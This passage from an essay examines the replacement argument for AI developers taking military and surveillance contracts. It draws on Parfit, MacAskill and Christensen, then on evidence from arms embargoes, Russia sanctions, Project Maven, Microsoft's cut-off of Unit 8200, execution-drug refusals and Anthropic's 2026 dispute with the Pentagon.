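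Parfit then describes two cases in which X tricks someone into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. In Case Two, Y would have killed him even without the poison. X and Y together harm the victim, so Y acts wrongly, although the only difference he made was to spare the victim some pain. In Case Three, Y acts only because the victim is already dying, and the death is a side effect of something Y does to save another person's life. Parfit concludes that Y harms nobody in Case Three and does what he ought to do, while X is the real murderer.

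The cases differ in whether Y would have killed the victim without X, and AI developers can differ in a similar way. A developer that would have signed the surveillance contract even if no competitor had wanted it is like Y in Case Two, and it cannot excuse itself by pointing to a competitor whose plans played no part in its decision. A developer that signs only because a worse supplier would otherwise do the work is closer to Y in Case Three. If its limits really do reduce the harm, Parfit's reasoning implies that it ought to sign. The comparison is imperfect because the victim has already swallowed the poison, whereas a competitor can still refuse the contract.

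Parfit's definition of the group has an awkward result when one includes the customer. An agency could prevent the surveillance on its own by not ordering it, so the agency alone is the smallest group that could have prevented the harm, and no supplier is to blame, however eager it was. If one instead holds the agency's plans fixed and considers only the suppliers, the group contains every firm that would have taken the contract, including those that never got it. Neither result fits the ordinary view that the firm that did the work is more to blame than a firm that would have done it.

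A few years later Parfit abandoned the appeal to groups. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that a consequentialist only needs to ask what each person should do, treating everyone else's behaviour as part of the circumstances. Two people can each do the best they can, given what the other does, and still produce a worse result than they could have produced together. One may say that *they* acted wrongly, but it doesn't follow that either of them did. This makes it harder for a consequentialist to object when a more careful developer signs a contract that a competitor would certainly have signed otherwise.

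In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit had added that someone who does the best act available to him alone may still have failed if he could have persuaded a group to do something better. The later view doesn't remove this duty to persuade others, because persuading people is an individual act with its own consequences. A developer should therefore try to change its competitors' plans before taking them as given.

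### MacAskill's argument for controversial careers

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives career advice based on what would happen if someone else took the job. His example is Sophie, a graduate who wants to help the world's poor. She can work for a charity as a doctor on $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000 and give two thirds of it to the best charities she can find. If she would save ten lives a week as a doctor, and the person who would otherwise have the post would save nine, her contribution is one life a week. The person who would otherwise have the well-paid job would probably give away very little, so almost all the good that Sophie's donations do would not happen without her.

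MacAskill then turns from harmless well-paid jobs to careers he calls morally controversial, such as working for an oil company or an arms manufacturer, or speculating on wheat in ways that make food prices less stable for the poor. These jobs may pay more because fewer people want them. If Sophie turns one down, somebody else will do it, and much of the harm will happen anyway. She should therefore subtract her replacement's harm from her own, just as she subtracted the replacement doctor's nine lives from her ten.

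The obvious objection is that Sophie would be harming some people to help others, like a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five. MacAskill replies that she isn't doing this if nobody ends up worse off. Suppose Sophie becomes a petroleum engineer and causes no more carbon emissions than her replacement would have. Her donations help some of the world's poorest people, and her job makes none of them worse off. He argues that they would all ask her to take the job if they understood the situation. This makes her case like Jim's, and MacAskill points out that Williams himself supposed the utilitarian is "probably right" about Jim.

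Often, however, taking the job changes *who* suffers. A wheat trader makes different trades from the ones her replacement would have made, so she harms some people who would otherwise have been fine. MacAskill's defence is that she foresees this harm but does not intend it. If she does less harm than her replacement, she resembles someone who diverts a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. She then has a moral reason to take the job even if it pays no more than a harmless one. If she does at least as much harm as her replacement, her donations have to do far more good than she does harm, just as saving a hundred and one people would not justify killing a hundred civilians as a side effect.

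MacAskill answers the objection from integrity by arguing that many people have no deep commitment against such work, and that others have misunderstood their own commitments. A campaigner who hates oil companies because they damage the climate may find that working for one is the best way for her to protect it. Friedrich Engels hated working in a capitalist firm but did so to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, but he deliberately ran them less efficiently than someone else would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

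A developer that sells to the Pentagon isn't giving away two thirds of its revenue, so it can't use the part of the argument that depends on donations unless the contract pays for something equally valuable. It can still use the comparison with the train. MacAskill's reasoning gives it a moral reason to sign if its replacement would be worse, but if its replacement would be just as careful, it needs a large separate benefit to justify signing.

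But the appeal to intentions may not apply to AI developers. The wheat trader would be just as happy if no one went hungry because of her. A developer that sends engineers to make a surveillance tool work better wants the surveillance to succeed, at least while its engineers are doing that job. It can more plausibly call the harm a side effect when it sells a general-purpose model for many uses and the agency finds the harmful use itself.

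MacAskill also claims less than people who borrow the argument may want. He ranks careers by how "ethically preferable" they are, meaning how much altruistic reason someone has to choose them, and he says explicitly that he isn't discussing what anyone is obliged to do. He accepts that colleagues may corrupt an idealist, and suggests announcing one's intentions so publicly that abandoning them would be embarrassing. Published red lines could have that effect on a company, though having public policies on military work didn't stop OpenAI or Google from changing them.

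### Would the argument excuse any job at all?

MacAskill excludes careers he calls reprehensible, such as working as a hit man, a concentration camp guard or a child trafficker. He thinks a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such a job, and that doing it would destroy her influence on others. He also thinks the reasons against a career that don't depend on overall consequences are much stronger for these jobs.

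The blog post *If you want to do the most good*, published by Oxford's Uehiro Centre, argues that the exclusion doesn't work and that replaceability "has no moral limit to what it can justify". People who do dreadful things often think of themselves as good. The drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses, schools and health centres. Reputation is no better a guide, because some drug dealers are popular where they live, while many people despise bankers. If the case against being a hit man rests on such facts, it fails wherever the facts differ. Glover had noticed the problem in 1975, when he wrote that there would always be someone to work as a hired killer or as chief torturer for the South African police.

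In a comment under the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a clearer limit. He suggested that reprehensible jobs involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights, while people in controversial jobs contribute to harm indirectly, through a system they didn't create. The post's author replied with the example of ten hit men who each give the victim a tenth of a fatal dose of poison. No single dose would kill the victim, but all ten have a reprehensible job.

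Chappell's limit is still the most promising, and the case of the ten poisoners doesn't refute it if taking part in a planned murder violates the victim's rights, whatever the size of the dose. But then the limit depends entirely on the idea of rights. Comparing a person with her replacement doesn't rule out any job, so anyone who uses the replacement argument needs a limit from somewhere else. A developer's red lines can be that limit. By drawing them, the developer accepts that it will sometimes leave harmful work to a worse supplier, and it should explain why it does so for mass surveillance, say, but not for planning air strikes.

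Schindler is a difficult case for anyone who thinks such a limit should be absolute. He supplied a genocidal government, and hardly anyone thinks he should have left his factories to an enthusiastic Nazi. But he was secretly working against his customer. An AI company that signs with the Pentagon promises to do the job well, and may do it better than its replacement would have. If the more careful firm also has a much more capable model, people harmed by its use could be worse off than if a less careful competitor had taken the contract.

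### Why an arms sale can hurt people who would have been attacked anyway

In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), Christensen attacks the inconsequence argument, the arms-trade version of the claim that refusing to supply changes nothing. A consequentialist can accept most of his replies.

Christensen first distinguishes "the sale made no difference" from "the sale probably won't make a difference". Suppose an exporter has good evidence that nobody else is offering a regime the same weapons, sells them anyway, and later discovers that another supplier had been ready all along. The sale made no difference, but the exporter was lucky. Now suppose an official authorises a sale without looking at the evidence, and that sale also turns out to make no difference. Someone who cared about the victims would not have acted as either of them did. Christensen thinks sellers should start by presuming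 that a sale will matter, because customers usually choose a supplier for a reason, such as better weapons or a lower price.

Even if another supplier is certain to step in, a sale may still leave the victims worse off. When one more firm competes for the business, prices fall and the regime can buy more. If Britain sells to Bahrain more cheaply than the United States would, Bahrain's government can spend the savings on more weapons or on something else. To show that a sale makes no difference, the seller has to know how much the regime wants, when it wants it, who else can deliver then and at what price. The British government has issued licences with no limit on quantity and no record of value, and Christensen says nobody could know whether exports under such a licence make a difference.

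When several developers compete for an AI contract, the agency can bargain for weaker limits on use as well as lower prices. A developer that joins the bidding may therefore strengthen the agency's bargaining position even if it loses. It will miss this effect if it only compares itself with the firm that would replace it, because the effect occurs before anyone wins the contract.

Christensen's own main reply is that supplying weapons can also insult the people they are used against. When a government sells tear gas to a police force that uses it on peaceful protesters, the protesters can reasonably conclude that the seller doesn't care what happens to them. He calls this insult an expressed harm. Because it depends on how the victims understand the sale, they may suffer it even if the seller privately meant to sell only where it would make no difference. Offers and invitations to arms fairs,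 such as those Britain has sent to Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, can insult people too. A regime that buys a batch of weapons from one country can receive offers from ten. The physical harm from one country's weapons replaces the harm from another's, but each offer adds an insult.

This shows that the inconsequence argument fails in many cases, though perhaps not by much. Christensen accepts that an expressed harm does not settle the matter alone and, for simplicity, assumes that the sale does no good that would not otherwise have happened. That assumption fails in the lesser-harm version, because less surveillance or fewer wrongful killings would be a good. Someone whom the police are going to beat would surely put up with an additional insult if it meant fewer blows. So expressed harm can count against a developer that merely matches its replacement, but it will rarely outweigh a real improvement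 in safety. Expressed harm also requires that the victims know of the sale or offer, and most people will never learn what a model does on a classified network.

Christensen sketches an objection that does not depend on consequences. A seller who relies on the inconsequence argument profits from other people's misfortune, including the misfortune that somebody else is willing to arm their oppressors. He contrasts this with a funeral director, who also profits from misfortune but does so by easing it. He also borrows a variant of Jim's story from the philosopher Victor Tadros. In this version, only one villager will be killed, whatever Jim does, and the soldier offers Jim some jellybeans to do the killing himself. Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to accept, though the villager is no worse off. Christensen adds that Jim would be using the villager's death to get the jellybeans, while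 many arms exporters only foresee how a regime will use their weapons.

If a developer sets the same limits its replacement would, signing the contract mainly changes who gets the money, and the developer is uncomfortably like the man with the jellybeans. A developer that signs to reduce the harm, and succeeds, has a better claim to be like the funeral director. Christensen suggests that Britain might have made such a claim believable by giving a large part of its tear gas profits to Hong Kong's democracy movement. A developer could similarly pay for independent oversight of government surveillance, which would be more convincing than saying it regrets the work.

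### Complicity in work that someone else would have done

Someone who knowingly drives the getaway car in a robbery is complicit, even if the gang had a second driver. *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, an earlier paper by Christensen, applies this idea to the arms trade: a state that arms an oppressive regime "facilitates, and thus becomes complicit in" its crimes. The state is complicit because its weapons contributed to the crimes, even if the regime could have committed them with other weapons. Likewise, if a developer's model picks out a protester from millions of location records, the developer has contributed to what happens to her, regardless of what Grok would have found.

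Complicity requires a wrongful act. Christensen does not oppose the arms trade as such. Governments have a duty to keep their citizens safe and need weapons to do it, so someone must be allowed to make and sell them. The same reasoning supports selling AI to armed forces that defend people. A developer is complicit only in the wrongful uses that it knows about or could easily have expected. If its contract allows any lawful use, the developer will find it hard to claim later that it did not expect a lawful but abusive one.

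AI suppliers may be able to withdraw what they have supplied, which arms exporters cannot do. Christensen observes that a state that sends rebels its own troops or jets can recall them if the rebels start killing civilians, while a state that sends rifles has lost control of them. A model that a company runs and updates can be more like the troops than the rifles. If the company discovers a serious abuse and keeps the service running, it contributes again every day, now knowing what it is contributing to. So it matters more than it may seem that Altman said OpenAI would not switch off its models over a lawful military decision it disliked.

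Christensen also considers cases where the replacement supplier would be worse. Some people say that an oppressive regime should buy its weapons from a liberal democracy rather than from Russia or China, because the democracy may influence the regime and the money will not fund Russian or Chinese arms. He answers that competition between sellers lets the regime buy more weapons, that American weapons may make it better at oppressing people, and that a country that sells weapons cannot persuade others to stop. These are good reasons to doubt that the liberal seller does less harm. But if it does do less harm, the only objection left is its complicity.

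The weight of complicity then depends on whether it can ever be right to help with a wrong in order to make it smaller. A moderate view, on which it sometimes can, fits the cases better than an absolute ban. The ban would also require Jim to let nineteen people die, which most people will find too strict. On the moderate view, a developer whose limits would prevent a great deal of harm may sign, but it remains partly responsible for the harm its model does. It therefore has duties to the people harmed that an uninvolved company would not have, such as telling the public as much as secrecy rules allow and helping to put mistakes right. If the reduction in harm is small or doubtful, complicity is reason enough to refuse.

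### Blame, and a duty to bid

The managers who make these decisions don't know all the facts that philosophers stipulate in their examples. Parfit describes a case in which ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts while the water rises, and nobody knows which. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. If both shafts are equally likely, one should close the third gate, even though someone who knew where the miners were would close one of the other two. Parfit concludes that blame should depend on what people had reason to believe, not on how things turned out.

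If managers sign because they believe that a careless competitor is about to sign and that their own limits will hold, and either belief proves false, they are therefore excused if they had good evidence for both, but not if they only assumed them. Parfit says that a "credible joker" who gives people false information about what others will do deserves the blame for the bad result. An agency that negotiates with several developers has a reason to tell each of them that the others are ready to sign. A developer can reasonably believe this once or twice, but it should check such reports before it bases its defence on them.

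Even certain and accurate information may not show that signing is *required*. If a firm has a duty to take harmful work whenever it would do less harm than the next supplier, that duty must also cover firms that don't already have a contract. A cautious AI company that has never worked for the military would have to apply for the surveillance contract as soon as it learned that a careless firm was the favourite, underbid that firm if necessary, and hire more engineers if it was too small for the job. A thorough consequentialist can accept all this if the side effects are small enough. Companies that use the argument in public apply it to business they already have or want, and none of those quoted here has said that it would have to take on harmful work it didn't want.

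## Do militaries that lose one supplier find another?

In Williams's story, George's friend knows that a keener chemist will take the post, but governments and companies that predict another supplier will step in are usually guessing. Yousif, an analyst at the Stimson Center, recalls in *‘If we don’t sell them arms, someone else will’ is a myth* that the Trump administration made this prediction in 2019, when US lawmakers voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Yousif accepts that buyers can change suppliers, but says that doing so has financial, tactical and strategic drawbacks. Premise 1, that the work will go ahead anyway, therefore depends on how long the customer has to wait and how good the replacement is, as well as on whether one comes. The terms on which the replacement sells affect premise 2, that it would do more harm.

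### Arms embargoes

Most of the statistical evidence comes from arms embargoes. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes* (2008) covered 74 cases between 1990 and 2005 and found a notable effect on arms imports in about 30 per cent of them. *Can Arms Embargoes Stop the Weapon Transfers to Target States?* (Klomp, 2025) combined more than 150 estimates from earlier research and found a weak but statistically significant average effect. Comprehensive, mandatory embargoes imposed jointly by several countries reduced transfers of major weapons substantially, particularly in the first year. This would be consistent with buyers needing about a year to find new suppliers.

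Kuo and Spindel (2022) are more pessimistic. In *The Unintended Consequences of Arms Embargoes*, they traced where weapons were made as well as who sold them, and concluded that United Nations and European Union embargoes rarely stop a country from getting conventional weapons. Embargoes are among the few events that push countries to change suppliers, and embargoed countries often get around the ban by buying from countries that sell arms they don't produce. Moore (2010) found that exporting countries had systematically violated nearly every international arms embargo. An embargo may fail even if most exporters comply, since one willing seller with the right weapons may be enough.

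Baronchelli, Caruso and Ricciuti (2022) found in *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons* that embargoes reduced exports of small arms to the target country by 33 per cent, even though rifles and ammunition ought to be the easiest weapons to replace because so many countries make them. They used trade records for 9,275 pairs of countries from 1990 to 2017, and a model that predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their incomes and trade agreements. EU embargoes cut exports by 37 per cent, while UN embargoes had no significant effect. Baronchelli and colleagues had expected this difference, because a small group of similar countries can agree more easily and make more credible threats.

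They also looked for two common ways around an embargo, relabelling military weapons as sporting guns and importing them through a neighbour, and found no sign of either. But official trade records are unlikely to show smuggling. Bove and Bohmelt (2021), in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, studied imports of major weapons by 164 countries from 1960 to 2018 and found that they rose in countries neighbouring conflict states under embargo. Some of those weapons may then have crossed illegally into the embargoed states.

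All these figures describe refusals by many suppliers at once. If a whole group of countries refuses to sell and the buyer still gets about two thirds of its usual small arms, a single firm should expect its own refusal to achieve less.

### Sanctions on Russia

Western sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 allow a more precise measurement, because Russian customs data record individual shipments. The sanctions covered goods that had made up 36 per cent of the value of Russia's imports. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compared sanctioned and unsanctioned imports before and after the war began. Direct imports of sanctioned goods fell by 62 per cent relative to unsanctioned imports. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by almost 150 per cent. Total imports of the sanctioned products still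 fell by 27 per cent, so the new routes and suppliers made up for only about half of the loss. Russian firms that had relied on the sanctioned imports lost 14 per cent of their revenue.

Although the sanctions reduced imports on average, they did not reduce imports of critical components used directly in weapons production, presumably because the Russian state wanted those most and was ready to pay for them. The average is therefore weak evidence that a military would go without a high-priority system if its developer refused the contract.

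In the first section's example, a replacement supplier would do 100 units of harm and the more careful firm 70. If other sellers replace half of the lost supply, refusing leads to about 50 units, so refusing does less harm. If they replace nearly all of it, as they did for weapons parts, refusing leads to almost 100, so supplying does less harm. The figure of one half comes from sanctions by 35 countries, and a single firm should assume a higher one.

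Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, gives an idea of the delay. EU exports of embargoed goods to Russia fell by 73 per cent, and by 93 per cent for high-priority items such as microelectronics. Extra exports from countries friendly to Russia replaced about half of the lost value in 2022 and almost all of it in 2023. Egorov and colleagues found slower and less complete replacement, perhaps because they compared sanctioned products with the rest of Russia's imports, while Ito added up dollar values for the EU and a few other exporters.

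The two papers also disagree about who replaced the original suppliers. Ito thinks that China, India and Turkey mainly increased their sales of comparable goods to Russia, and found only limited evidence that they passed on European ones. Egorov and colleagues attribute almost the whole increase to goods made in other countries, particularly those that had imposed the sanctions. Their data are better suited to this question because they show each shipment's country of origin. If they are right, Russia often got the original suppliers' products through a reseller, which was at least more trouble than buying them directly.

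### Rifles, fighter jets and software

Some weapons are much harder to replace than others. According to the Stimson Center, a buyer can change suppliers most easily if it already has several, can make the weapon itself, has money and faces no urgent threat. Switching is harder if the buyer relies on the seller for spare parts, training and repairs. Many countries can supply a comparable rifle, but few can supply an advanced fighter jet, and a new jet has to work with the buyer's existing bases, weapons and maintenance crews.

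Turkey's experience shows how long this can take. The US Congress imposed an arms embargo on it in 1975, after Turkish troops occupied part of Cyprus. The resulting shortages led Turkey to invest in its own arms industry, which over several decades reduced the share of equipment the country buys abroad from 70 to 30 per cent. It still depends on American jets. When the United States expelled it from the F-35 fighter programme for buying Russian air defence missiles, Turkey threatened to buy Russian fighters but kept pressing for American F-16s, the type its air force was built around.

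Pakistan found another supplier more easily. It bought more from China whenever the United States suspended sales, but for a long time China was not an equal replacement, and during the Cold War it mostly supplied small arms and less advanced equipment. China's weapons have improved since then, so an American suspension now hurts Pakistan less. Similarly, a firm that refuses a contract because its competitors are years behind can expect to lose that reason as they catch up.

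AI services resemble jets in that few firms make the best models, and rifles in that a new model needs no new runways or spare parts. Most of the cost of switching comes from moving data, connecting the new system to the old ones and retraining staff. The Stimson Center expects narrow restrictions to drive away fewer customers than a complete ban, because avoiding a narrow restriction may not be worth the expense of changing suppliers. If so, a developer with only two red lines would lose fewer customers than one that imposed a complete ban.

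### Google and Project Maven

Google began work in late 2017 on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to label objects in drone footage. After the press revealed the contract in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. On 1 June, executives told staff that Google would keep working on the contract until it ended in March 2019 but would not renew it (The Intercept, 2018), which gave the Pentagon nine months to prepare.

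By the time Google stopped building the image-recognition system, a replacement was ready. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over. Google would still rent that company ordinary cloud computing for some of the work, but not AI services. Google had worked with the Pentagon on the transition, and its internal ethics review had approved the new vendor.

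Several other firms also worked on the programme. ECS Federal had been its main support contractor since September 2017, before Google started, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*. The research group Tech Inquiry cites a Pentagon inspector general's report that counted four Maven contracts between September 2018 and February 2020, three of them with ECS Federal, and an agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. Microsoft started related work worth $30 million in 2019, and Amazon started work worth $20 million in 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon and Microsoft picked up $50m in US military drone surveillance contracts*. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) instead named Palantir as Google's replacement. Other technology giants had wanted the project from the start, and the Pentagon probably divided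 the work among companies that were already interested rather than replacing Google with a single firm.

The contracts show no obvious gap after Google left, and Maven survived. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which later took over the project, called it the "only performant" computer vision programme in the Pentagon. No public comparison exists between Google's image recognition and that of its successors, so the quality may have dropped for a while. The successors' terms are also largely unknown. Google's departure is therefore good evidence for the no-difference version of the replacement argument, but hardly any for the lesser-harm version, which depends on the new suppliers having been less careful.

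Maven's suppliers also became harder to replace. According to Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Palantir received a $91.2 million contract in September 2020, and the Pentagon later certified it as the only supplier of the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting tool. Agencies have a reason to exaggerate their dependence on one supplier, because such a certification lets them avoid competitive bidding. Still, a firm is harder to replace once a customer has built its procedures around that firm's software. Refusing before the first contract may therefore achieve less than refusing five years later, though by then the firm will have supplied the work in the meantime.

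### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, in a joint investigation with the Israeli magazine +972, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. According to Lawfare, intelligence sources said the unit had turned to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure to store a whole population's calls. By July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

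On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president announced that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Its reviewers did not open the ministry's files, to protect the customer's privacy, but they found evidence in Microsoft's own business records that supported parts of a Guardian report alleging such surveillance. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

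The unit had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft cut off its service. The Guardian's article had given it seven weeks' warning, and Ynetnews' *Microsoft's ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* cites several accounts that it had already withdrawn its data. CBS News reported that intelligence sources told The Guardian the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, but that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says only that the ministry "apparently planned" to use a competing cloud, and cites press reports for this. So the unit had a replacement in mind before it lost the service, but no one has publicly confirmed that Amazon took the recordings.

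Besides storing the calls, Azure offered real-time processing and models that find patterns in large numbers of communications. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that analysts did not expect paralysis, but thought the analysis used to prepare strikes in Gaza might temporarily become less efficient. Ynetnews wrote that moving the data, adapting to a new platform and training staff could take months, and named Amazon, Google and Oracle as possible suppliers. Amazon and Google were obvious candidates because they had beaten Microsoft years earlier to a contract for cloud services to Israel's ministries and armed forces, as Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender* reported.

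In May 2026, about eight months after the cut-off, The Jerusalem Post reported estimates that defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. Microsoft was left mainly with simple products such as desktop software. Both sides reportedly wanted to renew their contract at the end of the year, but on a smaller scale. If these estimates are right, the ministry moved far more than Microsoft had switched off. The Stimson Center would predict the opposite for a narrow restriction. The ministry may have reasoned that a supplier willing to disable one service could disable others, though it may also have had ordinary commercial reasons.

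Unlike Google's case, this one also offers some evidence about terms. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* contrasts Microsoft with Google and Amazon, which had agreed to let Israel's security establishment use their technology extensively. That supports premise 2 as far as the agreed terms go, but it doesn't show that surveillance of Palestinians increased after the move, which would be the relevant harm.

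### When drug makers refused to supply executions

American prisons had far more trouble replacing the drugs they used for lethal injections. Until 2011 most states with the death penalty used an anaesthetic called sodium thiopental. Its only American maker, Hospira, planned to produce it in Italy, but gave up the drug when the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none would be used in executions. Many states switched to pentobarbital. Its Danish maker, Lundbeck, then had its distributor refuse orders from prisons that carried out executions. The EU restricted exports of such drugs for executions later in 2011. Pfizer closed the last open-market source of federally approved drugs used in executions when it tightened its controls in 2016.

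Some states found replacements, though the search was often slow and the replacements were often worse. Texas turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. Several states passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret. Others used midazolam, a sedative that many medical experts doubt can reliably keep a prisoner unconscious. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024. South Carolina went 13 years without an execution, until a new secrecy law helped it buy pentobarbital. Ohio's governor has repeatedly postponed executions because the drugs are hard to get.

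The refusals therefore delayed some executions by years and may have made others more painful. In the terms of the first section's inequality, they made replacement slower and less certain but may have made the replacement more harmful. A drug maker that wanted fewer executions had a good reason to refuse, though one that cared only about prisoners' suffering during an execution might have had a reason to keep selling.

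| Case | Was there a replacement? | Delay | Quality | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven | Yes, probably several firms | No visible gap after nine months' notice | No public comparison | Largely unknown |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | Amazon reportedly planned for the recordings; Amazon and Google for other work | Little or none for storage, about eight months for much of the rest | Analysts expected a temporary loss | Reportedly looser |
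| Western goods, Russia | For about half of the lost imports, and fully for critical weapons parts | Up to about two years | Often the same goods through third countries | Sellers not bound by the sanctions |
| Drug makers, executions | In some states | Up to 13 years | Often worse | Often secret |

The drug makers succeeded where Google and Microsoft did not partly because there were few approved makers and all of them eventually refused, some with the backing of European law. Refusing also cost them very little, because an execution uses a tiny amount of a drug and they earned their money from hospitals, which may well have preferred a supplier with no connection to executions. Google's executives, by contrast, had thought Maven could grow to $250 million a year. A competitor that takes over military AI work can hope for a large and lasting business, so AI developers have much more reason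 than drug makers to replace a supplier that refuses.

### The refusals nobody hears about

Google's and Microsoft's refusals are well known because leaks and staff protests came first, and both involved work that the customer badly wanted. If a company quietly declines to bid and the agency then drops the idea, the public usually doesn't hear about it, and nobody knows how often this happens. Counting only the famous cases may therefore make replacement look more certain than it is. The case of the execution drugs is famous because replacement was so difficult, and it is no more typical.

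Embargo studies partly avoid this problem by covering many cases, including obscure ones. But those cases aren't a random sample, because governments often impose embargoes on countries at war, which will go to great trouble to get weapons. An agency that merely likes the idea of a new AI tool might give up much sooner.

The technology cases also do not show how a military copes when it loses a supplier whose product is clearly better than anything its competitors can offer. When Google and Microsoft refused, several large companies sold cloud storage and image recognition.

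## What happened after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026, the military's most sensitive AI work depended on the company's model, Claude. The refusal therefore tested premise 1, that the work will go ahead anyway, in a case where the supplier was far harder to replace than Google or Microsoft had been. The Pentagon agreed terms with a substitute about a day later but needed more than six months to move most of its classified work to other models.

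### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, versions of Claude made for national security customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of two lawsuits over the dispute. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. So although three competitors won contracts of the same size in July 2025, Anthropic had a long head start on classified work. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that, until the week of the refusal, Anthropic was the only one of the four companies approved for classified settings.

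Most of the dependence came through other companies' software. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, noted that the military got Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Palantir's targeting tool, the Maven Smart System, used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's tools, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Engineers who switch such a system to another model have to retest its prompts and workflows, because a prompt tuned for one model may work badly with another.

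Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called this reliance a mistake, Vincent reported. He asked reporters to imagine that the one model had come from a developer that "hadn't kept up with the frontier", which would have left troops stuck with a poor tool.

### The negotiations and the refusal

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025 over GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted to add Claude to this unclassified platform, but told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its two red lines. From December, Michael and Amodei exchanged draft wording by email. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong vendor.

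On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. According to an account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without the restrictions.

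Hegseth asserted premise 1 as a bargaining tactic, but his threat to compel Anthropic suggests that he did not fully believe it. A customer has little reason to force one supplier to sell if another can do the job equally well. The facts at the time only partly supported him. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and had just received approval for classified use, so a willing replacement existed. But Axios reported that xAI's model, Grok, was "not seen as a wholesale alternative to Claude".

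In Anthropic's answer on 26 February, Amodei wrote that his "strong preference" was to keep serving the Pentagon with the two safeguards in place, whereas Google had decided to leave Maven. The Pentagon could have kept buying Claude on the existing terms but chose to find another supplier. The case therefore shows how a customer reacts to a supplier that insists on its limits, which may differ from how it reacts to one that leaves.

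### A new supplier in a day, and the old one at war

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that afternoon that the company was working toward a deal with the Pentagon, and he announced it a few hours later.

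OpenAI and the Pentagon reached a deal so quickly partly because they were already talking. Axios reported that the dispute had sped up their discussions about moving ChatGPT onto classified networks. The signing date is therefore better evidence of how far negotiations had progressed than of how soon OpenAI's models could replace Anthropic's.

The United States attacked Iran that same weekend. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who said the armed forces used Claude in the attack and kept using it afterwards. The Pentagon did not explain what Claude did. The phase-out period in Trump's order allowed this use, but it shows that the new agreement with OpenAI had no immediate effect on operations.

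The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after reaching its deal with OpenAI. Hegseth signed a formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, five days after the OpenAI deal, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language with the message "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day. Michael may have wanted to avoid changing models in the middle of a war, but he is unlikely to have kept negotiating if he thought ChatGPT could replace Claude immediately.

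### How long the replacement took

On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving the Iran operations off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). But heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* quoted him as expecting the replacements to be ready "very soon".

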